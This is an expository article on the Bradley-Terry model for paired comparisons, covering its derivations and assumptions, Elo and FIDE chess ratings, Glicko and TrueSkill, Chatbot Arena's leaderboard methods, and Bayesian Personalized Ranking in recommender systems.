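# The Bradley-Terry model in sports ratings, recommender systems and human feedback on language models

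## The Bradley-Terry model and what it assumes

The Bradley-Terry model is a probability model for comparisons between two items. It gives each item one number, its strength, and the gap between two strengths determines the chance that one item beats the other. Statisticians mostly use the model to find the strengths that best account for a record of wins and losses. It is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, although the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already applied it to chess in the 1920s.

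In sport, the items are players or teams, and the model underlies the Elo ratings of chess. In recommender systems, they are films, songs or products, and the results come mostly from behaviour such as clicks and purchases. In human feedback on language models, a judge reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better, and developers use many such judgements to rank models on a leaderboard or to compute a reward for training one. The rules of chess determine who won a game, but no comparable rules determine which answer is better, and a second judge may disagree with the first. How much of what makes the model work for games still holds when the result is an opinion about a text?

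### The formula and the Elo scale

Give item A a positive number a and item B a positive number b. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, describes such numbers as measures of "worth". Under the model,

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

so an item of worth 2 beats an item of worth 1 two times in three, at odds of 2 to 1. An item's strength is the natural logarithm of its worth. With s = ln a and t = ln b, the same formula becomes

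P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − t)))

This is the logistic function of the difference s − t. Its S-shaped curve passes through one half when the strengths are equal, is steepest there, and flattens towards 1 as s − t grows.

The Elo ratings used in chess are these same strengths multiplied by 400/ln 10, about 173.7. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, 200 points gives 76% and 400 points gives 91%.

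Suppose A has 2 to 1 odds of beating B, and B has 3 to 1 odds of beating C. On the Elo scale, A leads B by 120 points and B leads C by 191, so A leads C by 311, which gives A 6 to 1 odds of beating C, or an 86% chance. The model gives this prediction even if A and C have never met, and it is useful because it can fill in every missing pairing this way from the pairings that took place. But the prediction can be wrong if C has a style that troubles A, because the formula has no term for how two particular players match up.

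### Fitting strengths to a set of results

For any set of strengths, the formula gives a probability for each recorded result. If the results are independent, the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole record, called the likelihood. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the strengths that maximize the likelihood. This is a batch fit because it uses all the results at once. Elo's chess system instead uses an online update, which makes a small correction to the two players' ratings after each game.

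At the maximum, every item's actual number of wins equals the number the model predicts for it, given the opponents it faced. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives an example in which three teams play each other 15 times. F beats G by 10 games to 5, F beats H by 12 to 3, and G beats H by 10 to 5. Worths of 4, 2 and 1 for F, G and H fit these results exactly. For instance, the model predicts that F wins two thirds of its games with G and four fifths of its games with H, which makes 22 wins, the number F has. If H plays each of the others six times as often, with the same proportions of wins, its total rises from 8 wins to 48, but the fitted worths stay the same. An undamped version of PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine, puts H first on this second schedule, because it counts H's many wins in its favour without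 offsetting them against its even more numerous losses.

A simple iteration finds the worths, which can't be calculated directly from a formula. It starts with any positive worths. For each item, it adds up 1/(own worth + opponent's worth) over all the item's games, then divides the item's number of wins by that sum to get its new worth. It repeats this until the worths stop changing. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, shows that each round raises the likelihood and that, under a condition described below, the worths always converge to the one set that maximizes it. Software can also fit the model as a logistic regression, which is usually faster.

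This calculation depends on the results only through each item's total wins. For a fixed schedule, two seasons with the same win totals produce the same strengths, regardless of who beat whom. The win totals are therefore a sufficient statistic. Hamilton and colleagues illustrate this with a five-team tournament in which every pair meets once. The last column gives their worths converted to the Elo scale, with team E at zero.

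| Team | Beat | Wins | Worth | Elo scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 7.57 | 352 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | 7.57 | 352 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 2.75 | 176 |
| D | E | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |

D and E finish level, although E's one win came against a joint leader and D's came against E. Whenever every pair meets equally often, the fitted strengths rank the items by total wins, so a league table would give the same ranking. Zermelo proved this for chess tournaments, and Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber showed in 1963 that no other model based on differences in strength has this property, as Glickman recounts in *Introductory note to 1928*, a commentary on Zermelo's paper.

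That feature is attractive for a sports league, since most leagues already rank by wins, but it means the ratings don't show that A beat B, B beat E, and E beat A. If this pattern kept recurring, it would be evidence that one scale cannot describe these teams. The fitted model gives E a 12% chance of beating A. Checking whether the model holds therefore requires the individual results.

### What the results cannot reveal

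Adding 100 points to every rating changes no win probability, so the data can determine the differences between strengths but not their level. The level is set by convention. Zermelo made the worths in his worked example add up to 100, and the usual practice today is to make the strengths add up to zero. This hardly matters in chess, because a player's purpose is to beat other players. It matters more for answers from a language model, because two excellent answers can differ in strength by the same amount as two useless ones, and the comparisons can't distinguish the two cases.

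An unbeaten item also causes a problem, because its estimated rating is infinite. Suppose A has won all ten of its games with B, and neither has played anyone else. The probability of that record is 39% if A is rated 400 points above B, 91% if the lead is 800 points, and 99% if it is 1,200 points. Every larger lead makes the record more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum. Similarly, an item that has lost every game has an estimated rating of minus infinity.

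Lester Ford stated the general condition in 1957. For every division of the items into two groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first at least once. Hunter explains that if two groups have never met, there is no basis for rating one against the other. If they have met and one group won every time, doubling the worth of all its members always raises the likelihood. Real competitions easily break this condition. Hunter fitted an extension of the model, which handles finishing orders instead of pairs, to the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. Four of the 87 drivers had come last in every race they entered, so Hunter had to remove them to get finite ratings for the other 83.

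A Bayesian fit avoids this problem. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes how strengths are likely to be spread, and updates it with the game results. An unbeaten player then gets a high but finite rating, and Glickman points out that the method works even when some groups of players have never played each other. The ratings depend partly on the prior, which may affect the rating of a player with few games more than the results do.

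Single answers from a language model are an extreme case, because an answer compared only once has either won or lost every comparison it appears in. Reward models avoid giving each answer a separate strength. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, describe them as a special case in which a function, usually a neural network, computes the score from the answer's features.

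### Chess, handwriting and roast pork

The model has dealt with opinions from the start, though it is commonly thought of as a sports method that other fields later borrowed. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone published a theory of how people compare things such as weights, shades of grey, children's drawings and specimens of handwriting. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he stated that such judgements have no objective standard of correctness. His theory used the proportion of judgements that agreed with one another, whether or not anyone could tell if they were right.

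Zermelo's paper followed in 1928 (later authors often date it to 1929). Zermelo wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs met more often than others, and he applied his method to the New York tournament of 1924, which the former world champion Emanuel Lasker had won. Lasker, also a mathematician, wrote to Zermelo the next year to say that no one had applied probability theory to the problem before. Little work on the subject followed for about 25 years.

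Bradley and Terry arrived at the same formula in 1952 without knowing of Zermelo's work. Bradley writes of an interest that began with tests of taste and smell, for which no measuring instrument exists. Tasters tire if they face too many samples at once, but they can manage two at a time. One example in the 1952 paper concerned roast pork from pigs on different diets. Ford reached the model in 1957, apparently also unaware of his predecessors. Arpad Elo's chess ratings, which Glickman traces to the same basis, came into use in the United States in the early 1960s and worldwide in the early 1970s.

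In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed, as a general axiom of choice, that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. From that alone it follows that each option has a worth, and that people choose it from any set with probability equal to its worth divided by the total worth of the set. For a set of two, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. It is easy to find cases that violate the axiom. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between a car and a red bus, and a blue bus identical to the red one is then added. The axiom implies that the car's share falls from a half to a third, but in reality the car would keep its half and the two buses would split the other. Fang and colleagues mention this paradox and say that researchers keep the axiom largely because it makes the mathematics tractable.

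### Two ways to derive the formula

The shorter derivation assumes that A's odds against B, multiplied by B's odds against C, equal A's odds against C. This is how odds of 2 to 1 and 3 to 1 combined to make 6 to 1 in the worked example above. If a is A's odds of beating any chosen reference item R, and b is B's odds of beating R, then R's odds against B are 1/b. By the assumption, A's odds against B are a × 1/b, or a to b, so A beats B with probability a/(a + b).

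Hamilton and colleagues report an argument Thomas Jech made in 1983 for why odds should multiply. When A and C can be compared only through B, Jech counts A as having beaten C if A beats B and B beats C, counts C as having beaten A if both results go the other way, and otherwise draws no conclusion. In the example, the first outcome has probability 2/3 × 3/4, or one half, and the second has probability 1/3 × 1/4, or one twelfth, so the odds are 6 to 1. Jech called this the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". The argument shows what to infer about A and C when their results against B are the only evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the same odds will hold when A and C play each other.

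The other derivation begins inside the comparison, and it is Thurstone's. Each time a judge looks at an item, the item makes an impression of some value, and the value varies from one occasion to the next even for the same judge and the same item. The judge prefers whichever item makes the higher impression at that moment. An item's strength sets the usual level of the impression, and noise does the rest. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, assumed noise that follows the bell-shaped normal distribution and reached the law

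S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the usual levels of the two impressions, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much the impressions fluctuate, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations. The term x₁₂ is the proportion of judgements in favour of item 1, converted to standard deviations of a normal curve.

The Bradley-Terry formula comes out when the noise follows a Gumbel distribution instead, a lopsided curve that arises as the largest of many random quantities. Let the impression that A makes fall below x with probability exp(−a·exp(−x)), and likewise for B with b in place of a. A wins if its impression is at x and B's is lower. Adding this up over every x gives

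P(A beats B) = ∫ a·exp(−x)·exp(−(a + b)·exp(−x)) dx = a / (a + b)

In 1967, W. A. Thompson and Jagbir Singh proposed a psychological interpretation of the difference between the distributions. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, its noise is normal and Thurstone's model follows, whereas taking the strongest stimulus instead gives the Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry formula also gives each team's chance of winning when two teams score at random at rates a and b and the first to score wins.

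The choice of noise makes little practical difference in the middle of the range. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, the Bradley-Terry model gives A an 86% chance of beating C, while the normal curve gives almost 87%. Bradley also found the two models nearly interchangeable, citing a comparison on test data about typewriter carbon papers.

For judges of text, the derivation from noisy impressions is more natural because it does not require a true winner. It also shows what the simple formula leaves out. Thurstone's full law lets some items be more ambiguous than others and lets the two impressions be correlated. For example, a judge in a generous mood may overrate both items, while a striking item may make the other look worse. If all items are equally ambiguous and the impressions are uncorrelated, the law depends only on the difference in strengths. Thurstone recommended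 this version only for "rather coarse scaling". The theory also describes one person repeating the same comparison. Thurstone thought it was safe to apply it to a group "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the items. Most collections of human feedback contain many judges and few repeated comparisons, so they rely on this extension to groups.

### The assumptions

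The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a single number, which applies against every opponent. Fang and colleagues explain that in this model and a wide family of others, if A is at least even with B, and B with C, then A's chance against C is at least as high as both A's chance against B and B's chance against C. This is a demanding form of transitivity, and the Bradley-Terry model goes further because it also determines the exact odds. An accurate but curt answer and a friendly but vague one must both be rated on the same scale. In Bradley's long experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well, and when it failed, one of the products often had a characteristic the others lacked.

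The model also assumes that strengths stay fixed. A batch fit over ten seasons gives a tennis player the same strength at 18 and at 28. Fang and colleagues list this as a limitation and describe extensions in which strength varies with time or context. A language model with fixed weights does not change as an athlete does, but its strength is defined only relative to the people who judge it and the prompts they use, and both can change.

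The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of individual results, which is valid only if the results are independent given the strengths. Fifty judgments from one person with consistent taste contain less information than fifty judgments from fifty people, but the likelihood weights them equally. The standard analysis also assumes, as Fang and colleagues note, that the choice of which items to compare does not depend on their strengths. A round-robin tournament satisfies this assumption by design, but a website that shows some items more than others may not.

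The model also assumes a particular shape for the curve, which matters most when the rating gap is large. The underdog's predicted chance of winning keeps shrinking as the gap widens, from about 9% at 400 points to 1% at 800 and 0.1% at 1,200. But if judges click at random in one of every twenty comparisons, the weaker answer will get at least 2.5% of the votes, however bad it is. The formula predicts that share at a gap of about 640 points. Because the curve has no such minimum, a fit to these votes will tend to understate the largest gaps.

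Finally, the model assumes that only the two strengths affect the result. In chess, the player with the white pieces has an advantage, as does the home team in many sports, and a judge may favour the longer answer or the one on the left. Analysts can add a covariate for each of these effects if they have thought of it and measured it. Differences between judges are harder to handle, as the roast pork example of 1952 shows. Two judges each compared pork from three diets, five times for every pair. The first judge preferred the pork from diet 1 in one of ten comparisons, and the second in seven of ten. When fitted to both judges' results together, the model put diet 2 ahead, but the differences were no larger than chance would produce. When fitted to each judge's results separately, it showed clear preferences that differed between the judges. In Bradley's analysis, this disagreement accounted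 for nearly all of the departure from chance.

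## How Elo updates a rating after each game

A batch fit needs every result in one place. Elo's rule needs only two ratings and the result of one game, so chess players can work out their new ratings by hand. Let players A and B have ratings R and Q. A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400))

which is the Bradley-Terry win probability on the Elo scale. A's actual score S is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a draw. After the game,

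new rating of A = R + K(S − E)

new rating of B = Q − K(S − E)

The constant K, called the K-factor, is the most that one game can change a rating. The game transfers points between A and B without changing their total.

Suppose a player rated 1600 plays one rated 1400, with K = 20. The favourite's expected score is 0.76. If the favourite loses, S − E is −0.76 and 15.2 points pass to the underdog, which leaves the ratings at 1584.8 and 1415.2. The favourite would have gained only 4.8 points by winning and lost 5.2 by drawing. If the favourite wins 76% of such games and loses the rest, the many small gains and the few large losses cancel out. After the upset, the gap is about 170 points instead of 200, and the favourite's predicted chance of winning a rematch drops to 73%.

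Official chess ratings differ from this in a few details. FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, sets K at 40 for new players until they have completed 30 games and for juniors rated below 2300. K is 20 for most other players and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. FIDE takes expected scores from a printed table that is closer to Thurstone's normal curve than to the logistic one, so a 400-point lead gives an expected score of 92% instead of 91%. It also adds up S − E over a month of games, using the ratings published at the start of the month, before multiplying by K. When two players have different K-factors, the points one gains don't equal the points the other loses. If a junior with K = 40 plays an adult with K = 20, the junior's rating changes by twice as much as the adult's, in the opposite direction.

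### The update as a gradient step

The rule follows from the likelihood of a single game. Write s and t for the strengths of A and B before conversion to the Elo scale, and p for the probability that A wins. The log-likelihood of the result is

ℓ = S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)

As s rises, p rises at the rate p(1 − p). The slope of the log-likelihood is therefore

dℓ/ds = [S/p − (1 − S)/(1 − p)] × p(1 − p) = S − p

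and the slope in t is the same with the opposite sign. Moving s by a small multiple η of its slope makes the observed result more probable, and the new strength is s + η(S − p). Multiplied by 400/ln 10, this is Elo's rule with K = 173.7η. In machine learning η is called the learning rate, and K = 20 corresponds to a learning rate of about 0.115. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, write the rule this way and treat it as online gradient descent, a general method for making predictions one at a time. Its guarantees don't require the Bradley-Terry model to be true, though how well Elo then predicts is a separate matter.

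The batch fit chooses strengths so that each player's S − p terms add up to zero over all the games. Elo instead changes a player's rating after each game by K times that game's term, and never revisits the game. Because K stays fixed, the changes don't shrink as more games are played, and even a correct rating moves away from the true value after the next result.

### What K buys and costs

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose a player's rating is wrong, and the player faces opponents of about the same level whose ratings are right. Near an even match, each point of error changes the expected score by about 0.00144, so each game removes, on average, a fraction 0.00144K of the error. Luck in individual results also adds new error. If there are no draws, the two effects balance as follows.

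| K | Games needed to halve an error | Typical random error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 19 |
| 10 | 48 | 30 |
| 20 | 24 | 42 |
| 40 | 12 | 60 |

Doubling K halves the time a rating takes to catch up with a change in a player's strength, but increases the random error by about 40%. That is worthwhile for a twelve-year-old who improves by 200 points in a year, but not for a grandmaster whose strength has hardly changed in ten years. FIDE's schedule of K values follows this reasoning.

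Because later games count for more, the order of results affects the ratings. Suppose A and B start at 1500, with K = 20, and play each other twenty times, winning ten games each. If A wins the first ten and B the last ten, A finishes at 1466 and B at 1534. If B's wins come first, the ratings are swapped. A batch fit gives them equal strength in both cases, because it uses only the totals. Elo's ratings are more sensible if strengths change, since a player who has just lost ten games in a row is probably the weaker one now. If strengths are fixed, the 68-point gap is an error. FIDE's monthly totals remove the effect of order within a month but not between months.

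### Glicko and TrueSkill

When the K-factor depends on broad categories, very different players can get the same value. FIDE gives K = 20 to a club player with 31 games, to one with 3,000, and to someone returning after ten years away. Glicko, which Mark Glickman published in 1995, gives each player a second number, the rating deviation, which expresses the uncertainty about the player's strength as a standard deviation. A rating of 1500 with a deviation of 50 means the player's strength probably lies between 1400 and 1600. The deviation falls as the player completes games and grows during inactivity.

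The deviation then determines the step. For an opponent whose strength is known exactly, the equivalent of the K-factor is

K = q / (1/D² + q²E(1 − E)), with q = ln 10/400

where D is the rating deviation. The term 1/D² measures how much earlier results have already revealed about the player, and q²E(1 − E) measures how much one game adds. In an even match, a newcomer with a deviation of 350 has an effective K of 350 and gains 175 points by winning. A player with a deviation of 50 has an effective K of 14 and gains 7. If the opponent's own rating is uncertain, Glicko makes the step smaller, because beating a little-known opponent is weaker evidence.

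TrueSkill, which Microsoft introduced on Xbox Live in 2005, applies the same idea with Thurstone's normal noise in place of the logistic curve. It represents its estimate of each player's skill as a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation. After a game, the winner's mean rises and the loser's falls, each in proportion to that player's variance. A new player starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3. If the newcomer beats an established player with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, the newcomer's mean rises to 30.4, while the loser's falls by less than 0.1. Between games, TrueSkill widens each player's distribution slightly so that updates never shrink to zero and the rating can still follow changes in skill. Xbox Live leaderboards showed the mean minus three standard deviations, which kept players with a few lucky wins away from the top. TrueSkill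 also rates teams by adding up their members' performances.

Tracking the uncertainty in each rating improves predictions a little when players have few games. Tang and colleagues measured average log loss, a penalty for inaccurate probabilities that equals 0.693 if every prediction is 50%. On online chess games, with about 125 per player, the loss was 0.639 for Elo, 0.635 for Glicko and 0.631 for TrueSkill. They also tested votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous language models. Each model had about 23,000 votes, and all three systems had a loss between 0.660 and 0.661.

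### Inflation, deflation and FIDE's correction of 2024

Elo's rule uses only results within the pool of players, so if everyone improved by the same amount overnight, no rating would change. If a child enters the pool at 1000 and improves until the rating reaches 1800, and all players have the same K, the extra 800 points come from opponents. Their ratings fall although they play as well as before, which is called deflation. Inflation can occur when declining players lose points to others and then retire with fewer than they entered with. Ratings in a small, isolated pool can become badly inaccurate. *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* (Howard, 2026) gives the example of Claude Bloodgood, a prisoner who organized many events among a few low-rated inmates and in 1997 reached second place on the United States list, with a rating of 2789. A writer who examined the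 games put Bloodgood's real strength at 2300 at most.

Deflation became a practical problem for FIDE. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) compared ratings with results from five years of official games. Players with a 200-point lead scored 68% instead of the predicted 76%, so at K = 20 they could expect to lose 15 to 20 points over ten such games. Against opponents rated near 1400, players rated near 1000 performed at 1144, and players rated near 2000 performed at 1731. Their ratings differed by about 1,000 points, but their performances differed by less than 600. Sonas tried eight or ten ways of measuring this between 1000 and 2000, and each suggested that the real differences were about 60% of the listed ones.

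Sonas mainly blamed the formula that sets a player's first rating. Between 2010 and 2013, players who entered in the 1100s gained an average of 22 points in their first 15 rated games, a sign that they had entered too low. Their opponents lost points, became underrated themselves, and took points from others. The effect spread slowly up the list. Every January from 2010 to 2024, between 20,000 and 21,000 players had a rating of 2200 or more, even though the number of lower-rated players grew enormously.

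On 1 March 2024, FIDE added 0.40 × (2000 − rating) to every rating below 2000. A rating of 1000 became 1400 and 1500 became 1700, while the order of players stayed the same. The formula shrinks any gap between ratings below 2000 to 60% of its size. A 200-point lead became 120 points, for which Elo predicts a score of 67%, close to the 68% that Sonas had measured. FIDE also raised the minimum rating from 1000 to 1400, restored a limit on the rating gaps used in calculations, and began counting two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents in each newcomer's first rating. The Chess.com reporter TarjeiJS, in *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change*, put the share of players affected at up to 85%.

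That repaired the scale but did not necessarily stop the drift. Otto Milvang, a member of FIDE's Technical Commission, objected that talented juniors would keep climbing at the expense of established players. Milvang also pointed out that the mean rating was 1803 in Germany and 1298 in India, and that no one could tell whether the difference was real. Early evidence partly supports the objection. *FIDE rating changes*, an independent analysis, found only mild deflation after seven months, but newcomers entered at an average of 1571, below the old average entry rating, which converts to 1599 on the new scale. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (2025) found that the average rating was still falling by about one point a month by June 2025, but this figure is hard to interpret because the average also falls when weak players join.

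Players from different countries meet too rarely for their games to quickly correct mismatches between national rating pools. *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, an article by Ghita that promotes a book on rating reform, reports that more than 80% of FIDE-rated games in 2025 were between players from the same federation. In games against foreigners, Vietnamese players performed about 101 points above their ratings, and Swiss players 64 below theirs.

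All this makes it risky to compare ratings across years. Magnus Carlsen's rating of 2804 in December 2026 was his lowest since November 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), but similar ratings sixteen years apart don't show that he played equally well. Only Bobby Fischer and Anatoly Karpov passed 2700 in the early 1970s, while 35 players were above it in July 2026. Ratings alone can't show whether this increase reflects inflation or a larger number of strong players. Howard cites research that compared players' moves with a computer's choices and suggests that a 2700 player today is about as strong as one in 1971, which would mean that more players now reach that level.

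### Language models with fixed weights

A year-old vote comparing two language models with fixed weights is as informative as a new one, provided that the voters and their prompts are comparable. In that case, discounting old votes mostly adds noise to the ratings.

Chatbot Arena nevertheless began in 2023 with online Elo updates. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces the code from its notebook, which sets K to 4 by default. By the estimate above, even this small K leaves a random error of about 19 points. Five models on the December 2023 leaderboard were rated between 1102 and 1118, so errors of that size could easily have reordered them.

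Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models, then shuffled the same results into different orders and recalculated the ratings each time. When the better model won 60% of comparisons, its lead was stable. When it won close to half, a single order often gave the wrong ranking, especially with a large K. Averaging over at least 100 orders made the ratings much steadier. They found the same pattern in human judgements on 400 prompts. One model in the Flan family beat another by 64% to 36% and stayed ahead across the settings, but two Dolly models split the judgements 51 to 49, and their ranking depended on K and on the order of the results.

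A 51% win rate corresponds to a lead of only 7 points, which is smaller than the random error in the ratings. If two models play only each other, the gap between their ratings has a random error of about 53 points at K = 16 and 13 points even at K = 1. A very small K can also leave models in the wrong order. Boubdir and colleagues also simulated three models in which A easily beat B, and B narrowly beat C. With K = 1, C's average rating over 100 orders was 1361, still above B's 1343. B lost points directly to A, while C could lose them only through its games with B, and with such small updates C's rating had not yet fallen far enough. With K = 16, B's average rating was higher than C's. Averaging over shuffled orders also adds no evidence to the votes. Two equal models could easily produce a 51% share of 1,000 votes by chance, so the averaged ranking may be stable but wrong.

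LMSYS, the group that ran Arena, had also shuffled the votes. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), it describes trying to find a K that kept ratings stable but let new models rise quickly. It settled on averaging the ratings over 1,000 random orders of the votes. The averages were steady, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they included variation from the online calculation itself.

In December 2023, when it had more than 130,000 votes, LMSYS replaced this procedure with a batch Bradley-Terry fit. Online updates suit chess because results arrive from all over the world and players change, but Arena had its whole history in one place and most of its models were static. To get confidence intervals, LMSYS refitted Bradley-Terry to random resamples of the votes. New models with few votes now had wider intervals than established ones. The average ratings and the rankings barely changed,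 so the main gain was a better estimate of the uncertainty.

A batch fit relies more heavily than online updates on strengths staying fixed. LMSYS had been combining votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, and separated them for the new fit. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. Voters may have preferred the older version, but LMSYS also considered that Arena's users might have changed, or that the older version had not faced the models added later. It warned that companies can change the models they host without notice. Online updates remain useful where strengths change. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe using them for RedTeam Arena, which rates human players along with the models and the target phrases. They note that an online score "never converges" but, unlike a batch score, adapts when the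 data change.

### What "Elo" means on a leaderboard

A batch fit still needs a convention for setting the overall level of the ratings. If a leaderboard sets the average rating to 1,000 and then adds ten strong models, every older model's rating falls, even though the votes on those models haven't changed. To avoid this, the operator can shift all the ratings by the same constant so that a chosen reference model is always rated, say, 1,100. This preserves the differences between ratings and keeps new models from moving the whole scale. The reference model's rating has no margin of error because it is fixed by definition, and every other model's margin of error applies to the difference between its rating and the reference model's.

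This works only if the reference model and the judges' standards stay the same, and if recent comparisons link that model to current ones, directly or through other models. If visitors become less tolerant of an old model's mistakes, newer models' ratings will rise relative to that model's, even if the models themselves haven't changed.

The size of a point is also a convention. Angelopoulos and colleagues multiply the fitted coefficients by 400 and add 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings, a change they call "purely cosmetic". Multiplying by 400 gives the usual Elo scale only if the coefficients are base-10 logarithms instead of natural ones.

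On a leaderboard that uses a batch fit, "Elo" refers to the scale, not Elo's method of updating. The fit has no K-factor and transfers no points between models, and a new vote can change the rating of a model that wasn't in the comparison. A model with a 100-point lead is predicted to win 64% of the votes in a direct comparison, given that site's voters and the prompts they bring. A model rated 1,300 on one leaderboard may be weaker than a model rated 1,200 on another, because the two sites may have different reference models and different voters.

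## How recommender systems learn from pairs of items

Online shops and video services have little direct information about what their customers think, but they have extensive records of purchases, clicks and viewings. These records are called implicit feedback because they indicate preferences that customers never stated. They contain no losses. A record shows that a customer bought a kettle, but not which other products the customer passed over, or whether the customer compared it with anything. A recommender system therefore has to construct comparisons between items before it can use the Bradley-Terry model.

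The usual method is Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), which Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues first presented in 2009 (Rendle et al., 2012).

### From purchases to triples

BPR pairs every item a user has bought, clicked or watched with every item the same user has not. Each pair gives a triple (u, i, j), which counts as a win for item i over item j with user u as the judge. BPR does not pair two items that the user interacted with, or two that the user did not.

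Earlier methods labeled each taken item 1 and every other item 0, then trained a model to predict the labels. Rendle and colleagues objected that the items worth recommending later are among those labeled 0. A model flexible enough to fit the labels perfectly would score all those items 0 and couldn't rank them. BPR doesn't assume any order between two untaken items in training, so the model can still learn to rank them, as a recommender must.

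The model gives each user u a score x(u, i) for each item i. The probability that u prefers i to j is

p = σ(x(u, i) − x(u, j))

where σ is the logistic function. Training looks for the parameters that maximize

Σ ln σ(x(u, i) − x(u, j)) − λ‖Θ‖²

The sum runs over all triples, ‖Θ‖² is the sum of the model's squared parameters, and λ sets the size of this penalty.

The first part is the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, with a separate set of strengths for each user instead of one set for everybody. It depends only on the differences between one user's scores, so the scores can order films for one person but cannot show which of two people likes a film more. The penalty comes from a prior distribution centred on zero, which is why the method is called "Bayesian". The method needs this penalty because a user's taken items have beaten all the untaken ones and never lost to them, so Ford's condition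 for finite strengths fails for practically every user.

Free strengths for 10,000 users and 4,000 items would mean 40 million numbers, and one user's record would reveal nothing about the order of the items that user hadn't taken. Matrix factorization solves both problems. It gives each user a short list of numbers, w, and each item a list of the same length, h, and computes the score by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up:

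x(u, i) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ

The h values are features of the item, and the w values measure how much the user cares about each feature. Training finds the h and w values that best fit the triples, without anyone specifying what the features mean.

### Two users and three films

Suppose Ana watched a thriller, while Ben watched the thriller and a comedy. Neither watched a documentary. Ana's record gives two triples, in which the thriller beats the comedy and the documentary. Ben's gives two more, in which the thriller and the comedy each beat the documentary. With two features and λ = 0.1, the objective is highest when Ana's values are (1.25, 0.52), Ben's are (1.25, −0.52), and the films have the values below. (Rotating all the features together would give the same scores.)

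| Film | Features | Score for Ana | Score for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | (1.25, 0.30) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Comedy | (0, −0.60) | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Documentary | (−1.25, 0.30) | −1.4 | −1.7 |

For Ana, the thriller has an 88% chance of beating the comedy and a 96% chance of beating the documentary. No triple compares the comedy with the documentary for Ana, but based on the scores, the comedy has a 75% chance of beating the documentary, so the system would recommend the comedy. Ana's own choices don't show which of these two films she prefers, since each lost once to the thriller. The evidence comes from Ben, who shares Ana's taste for the thriller.

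Ana and Ben rank the films in the same order, but the strength of their preferences differs. The probability of preferring the thriller to the comedy is 88% for Ana and 75% for Ben. Another user, with the values (−1.25, 0.52), would rank the documentary first and the thriller last, even though the features of the three films are the same.

### Training on random triples

A realistic dataset produces far too many triples to process at once. One that Rendle and colleagues used, from the online shop Rossmann, has 426,612 purchases and 4,000 items, which makes nearly 1.7 billion. Their algorithm therefore draws one triple at random, makes a small correction, and draws again:

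w(u) changes by α[(1 − p)(h(i) − h(j)) − λw(u)]

h(i) changes by α[(1 − p)w(u) − λh(i)]

h(j) changes by α[−(1 − p)w(u) − λh(j)]

Here α is the learning rate. (The paper prints the penalty term with a plus sign, but its objective requires a minus.) The factor 1 − p is the S − E of Elo's rule, with S always equal to 1 because the taken item always wins. An Elo update changes only the two players' ratings, but here all users share the item features, so an update from a film Ana watches also changes Ben's scores.

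The order of the triples matters, as the order of games does in Elo. Going through the data user by user compares the same purchase with thousands of items the user didn't buy, one after another. In the Rossmann test, this made training much slower than drawing triples at random. With random draws, the number of steps needed grew only with the number of purchases, so training usually finished after using a small fraction of the triples.

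### How well it predicted

Rendle and colleagues tested BPR on the Rossmann data, with 10,000 customers, and on a Netflix sample with 10,000 users, 5,000 films and 565,738 ratings. They discarded the Netflix star ratings and tried to predict only which films a user would rate. For each user, they hid one item the user had taken and measured how often the model scored it above an item the user had never taken. This measure, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

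BPR beat the alternatives on both datasets. On Netflix, matrix factorization trained with BPR and 8 features did about as well as the same model with 128 features fitted to weighted 0 and 1 labels. Part of this advantage comes from measuring results by the AUC, because BPR's objective is a smooth version of it. The AUC gives a mistake near the bottom of a long list almost as much weight as one near the top, but users look only at the top. Rendle's later overview, *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (2021), recommends measures that emphasize the first few places.

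In the same experiment, Rendle and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the AUC of any single ranking shared by all users, even one chosen with the hidden test items in view. On the Netflix sample the bound was 0.8801, and the personalized models clearly exceeded it. A simple method that recommends items similar to those a user already has also exceeded it, so the result supports personal rankings in general more than it supports BPR. Still, a single list that ranked the films by their popularity among the hidden items reached 0.8794, which means it ordered almost 88% of the pairs correctly.

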